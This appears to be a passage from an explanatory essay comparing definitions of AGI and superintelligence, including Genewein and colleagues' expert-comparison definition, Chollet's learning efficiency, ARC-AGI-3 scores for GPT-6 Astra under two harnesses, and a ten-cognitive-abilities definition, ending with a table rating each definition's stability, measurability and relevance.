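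Genewein and colleagues mention counting tasks of "current and future human interest". This is the all-times reading with interest in place of price, and it has the same drawback: nobody can list the future tasks. They suggest the limit could also be probabilistic. For example, forecasters in 2029 might give robot repair a 20% chance of ever mattering to people, and count it a fifth as much as cooking. That would be easier to apply, but forecasts change with the news, so the definition would need to specify the forecast's date.

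### When humans improve

An AI can also stop counting as superintelligent because people get better. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors manage 85%. Ten years later, better scanners and training have raised the doctors' rate to 93%. The AI still gets 90% right, and diagnosis is as valuable as before, but the AI no longer surpasses humans.

This would happen under any definition that compares AI with the people of the day, however it chose the tasks. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a "moving target", so they limit their comparison group to the textbooks and technology of 2010. The group consists of tens of thousands of experts, who have ten years for each problem. An AI that surpasses them can't lose its status because of something people invent later.

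Nobody could run this comparison, however. Even with only 10,000 experts, each task would take 100,000 person-years, which would cost $10 billion at $100,000 per person-year. The experts would also have to forget everything people had learned since 2010. A judge could use history instead. If a large research field worked on a problem throughout the decade before 2010 without solving it, and an AI solves it in a year, that is some evidence that the AI surpasses such a group.

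Fixing the year of only the human experts' technology also creates a mismatch, because the tasks still change with human interest. By 2060 people may want help with machines based on the physics of the 2050s. Experts with 2010 technology would have to rediscover that physics first, while an AI built in 2060 could look it up. For new tasks the test would get easier every decade, and an AI might eventually pass because it had access to newer knowledge. Fixing the year of the tasks as well would prevent this, but the definition would then ignore new work, as the fixed-date reading does.

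### Efficiency in learning new tasks

François Chollet avoids having to predict new work by measuring how efficiently a system learns it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. The contribution of each task is, schematically,

skill × generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)

"Generalisation" here means how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. "Priors" are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and "experience" is the practice it gets. Suppose two systems start with 10 units of prior knowledge and reach a skill of 80 on an equally unfamiliar game, but the first needs 10 units of practice and the second needs 390. Leaving out generalisation, which is the same for both, the first scores 80/(10 + 10) = 4 and the second 80/(10 + 390) = 0.2, so the first is 20 times as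 intelligent, though they are equally skilled.

Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners, because an agent collects more reward if it learns early. But Legg and Hutter don't mind how an agent got its abilities, and would accept even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. Under Chollet's definition, the table would count as a huge amount of prior knowledge, which would reduce its score to almost nothing.

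Chollet's definition is the most direct answer to Togelius's doubts about newly invented work. A new job doesn't change how efficiently a system learns, so it can't take away the system's status.

Chollet is defining intelligence, however, and an efficient learner isn't necessarily superintelligent. It might learn any job in a day but never do it better than an average worker. Another AI might need a thousand times as much practice as a person but end up better at everything. It would score badly by Chollet's measure, but it could still transform the economy because, as Genewein and colleagues note, developers can copy an AI along with everything it has learned. If one copy spends a thousand years' worth of simulated practice on a new job, a million copies can start work the next day. A definition of superintelligence based on learning should therefore also require the AI to become better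 than people within a stated time.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test systems on problems they haven't seen before. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, the best AI score at release was 0.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

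On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context | 99.9% |

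The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the better one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is more relevant to what a customer could do with Astra and OpenAI's software together. Both results are from the same day, so the 37-point gap does not reflect progress over time. Because the gap is so large, a definition based on learning has to specify whether "the system" includes the software around the model.

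Even the lower score is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only do tasks like those in its training data. It makes Togelius's third premise harder to defend than it was in 2024. But even if Astra "saturates" the benchmark, as OpenAI claims, that doesn't mean it learns better than people. People can solve every game, so a perfect score would only put an AI level with them. The scores also don't account for how much Astra practiced on similar games during training, which Chollet's formula would count against it.

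A new job is also much harder to learn than a small game. Learning one may take months, involve other people or require a body, and workers have to remember next month what they learned today. Astra's score doesn't show that it could learn to repair robots in a muddy field. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* takes its tasks from psychology. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of many human ability tests, to pick ten abilities and gives each the same weight:

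- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

An AI qualifies as AGI when it matches a well-educated adult across all ten abilities. The list changes only when psychologists revise it. Evaluators can test each ability separately, which makes an AI's weaknesses easy to see. Aguilera Briones reports that the AI systems tested in 2025 had a "jagged" profile, with broad knowledge but a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. This weakness matters for new work because an AI that can't remember its first week in a job will have trouble getting better at it.

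The equal weights are as arbitrary as any others, and the human standard is too low for superintelligence. Raising the standard to the best person in each ability would help, but meeting it still wouldn't show that an AI could combine the abilities well enough to run a company or a laboratory.

### Stability, measurement and consequences

Whether the same AI systems count as AGI can depend on which of these definitions is used. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on cognitive abilities or on learning did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

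| Definition | Stable over time? | Easy to measure? | Relevant to consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's score | Yes, after someone chooses a reference machine | No, evaluators can only approximate it | Weakly, because toy problems outweigh real work |
| Genewein and colleagues' definition | Partly, because the human side has a date but human interest changes | No, because nobody could assemble the experts | Strongly, because it covers nearly everything people do |
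| Chollet's learning efficiency | Yes, though the tests go out of date | Fairly easy for games, hard for jobs | Moderately, because it concerns new work but not the level of skill an AI reaches |
| Ten cognitive abilities | Yes, unless psychologists revise the list | Yes, with existing kinds of test | Moderately, because abilities don't guarantee good work |

The most relevant definition in the table is also one of the hardest to apply, probably because AI's effect on people's lives depends on long, complicated tasks that involve other people, and these are expensive to set and slow to mark. Evaluators can score a game or a memory test in minutes, but they then have to argue that the result is relevant to work in hospitals and on building sites.

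Even when a definition is stable, its test may have to change. Chollet's definition dates from 2019, and the ARC-AGI benchmark is already in its third version. A new kind of puzzle becomes familiar once developers have seen it, so anyone who measures learning has to keep inventing new tasks, as displaced workers do.
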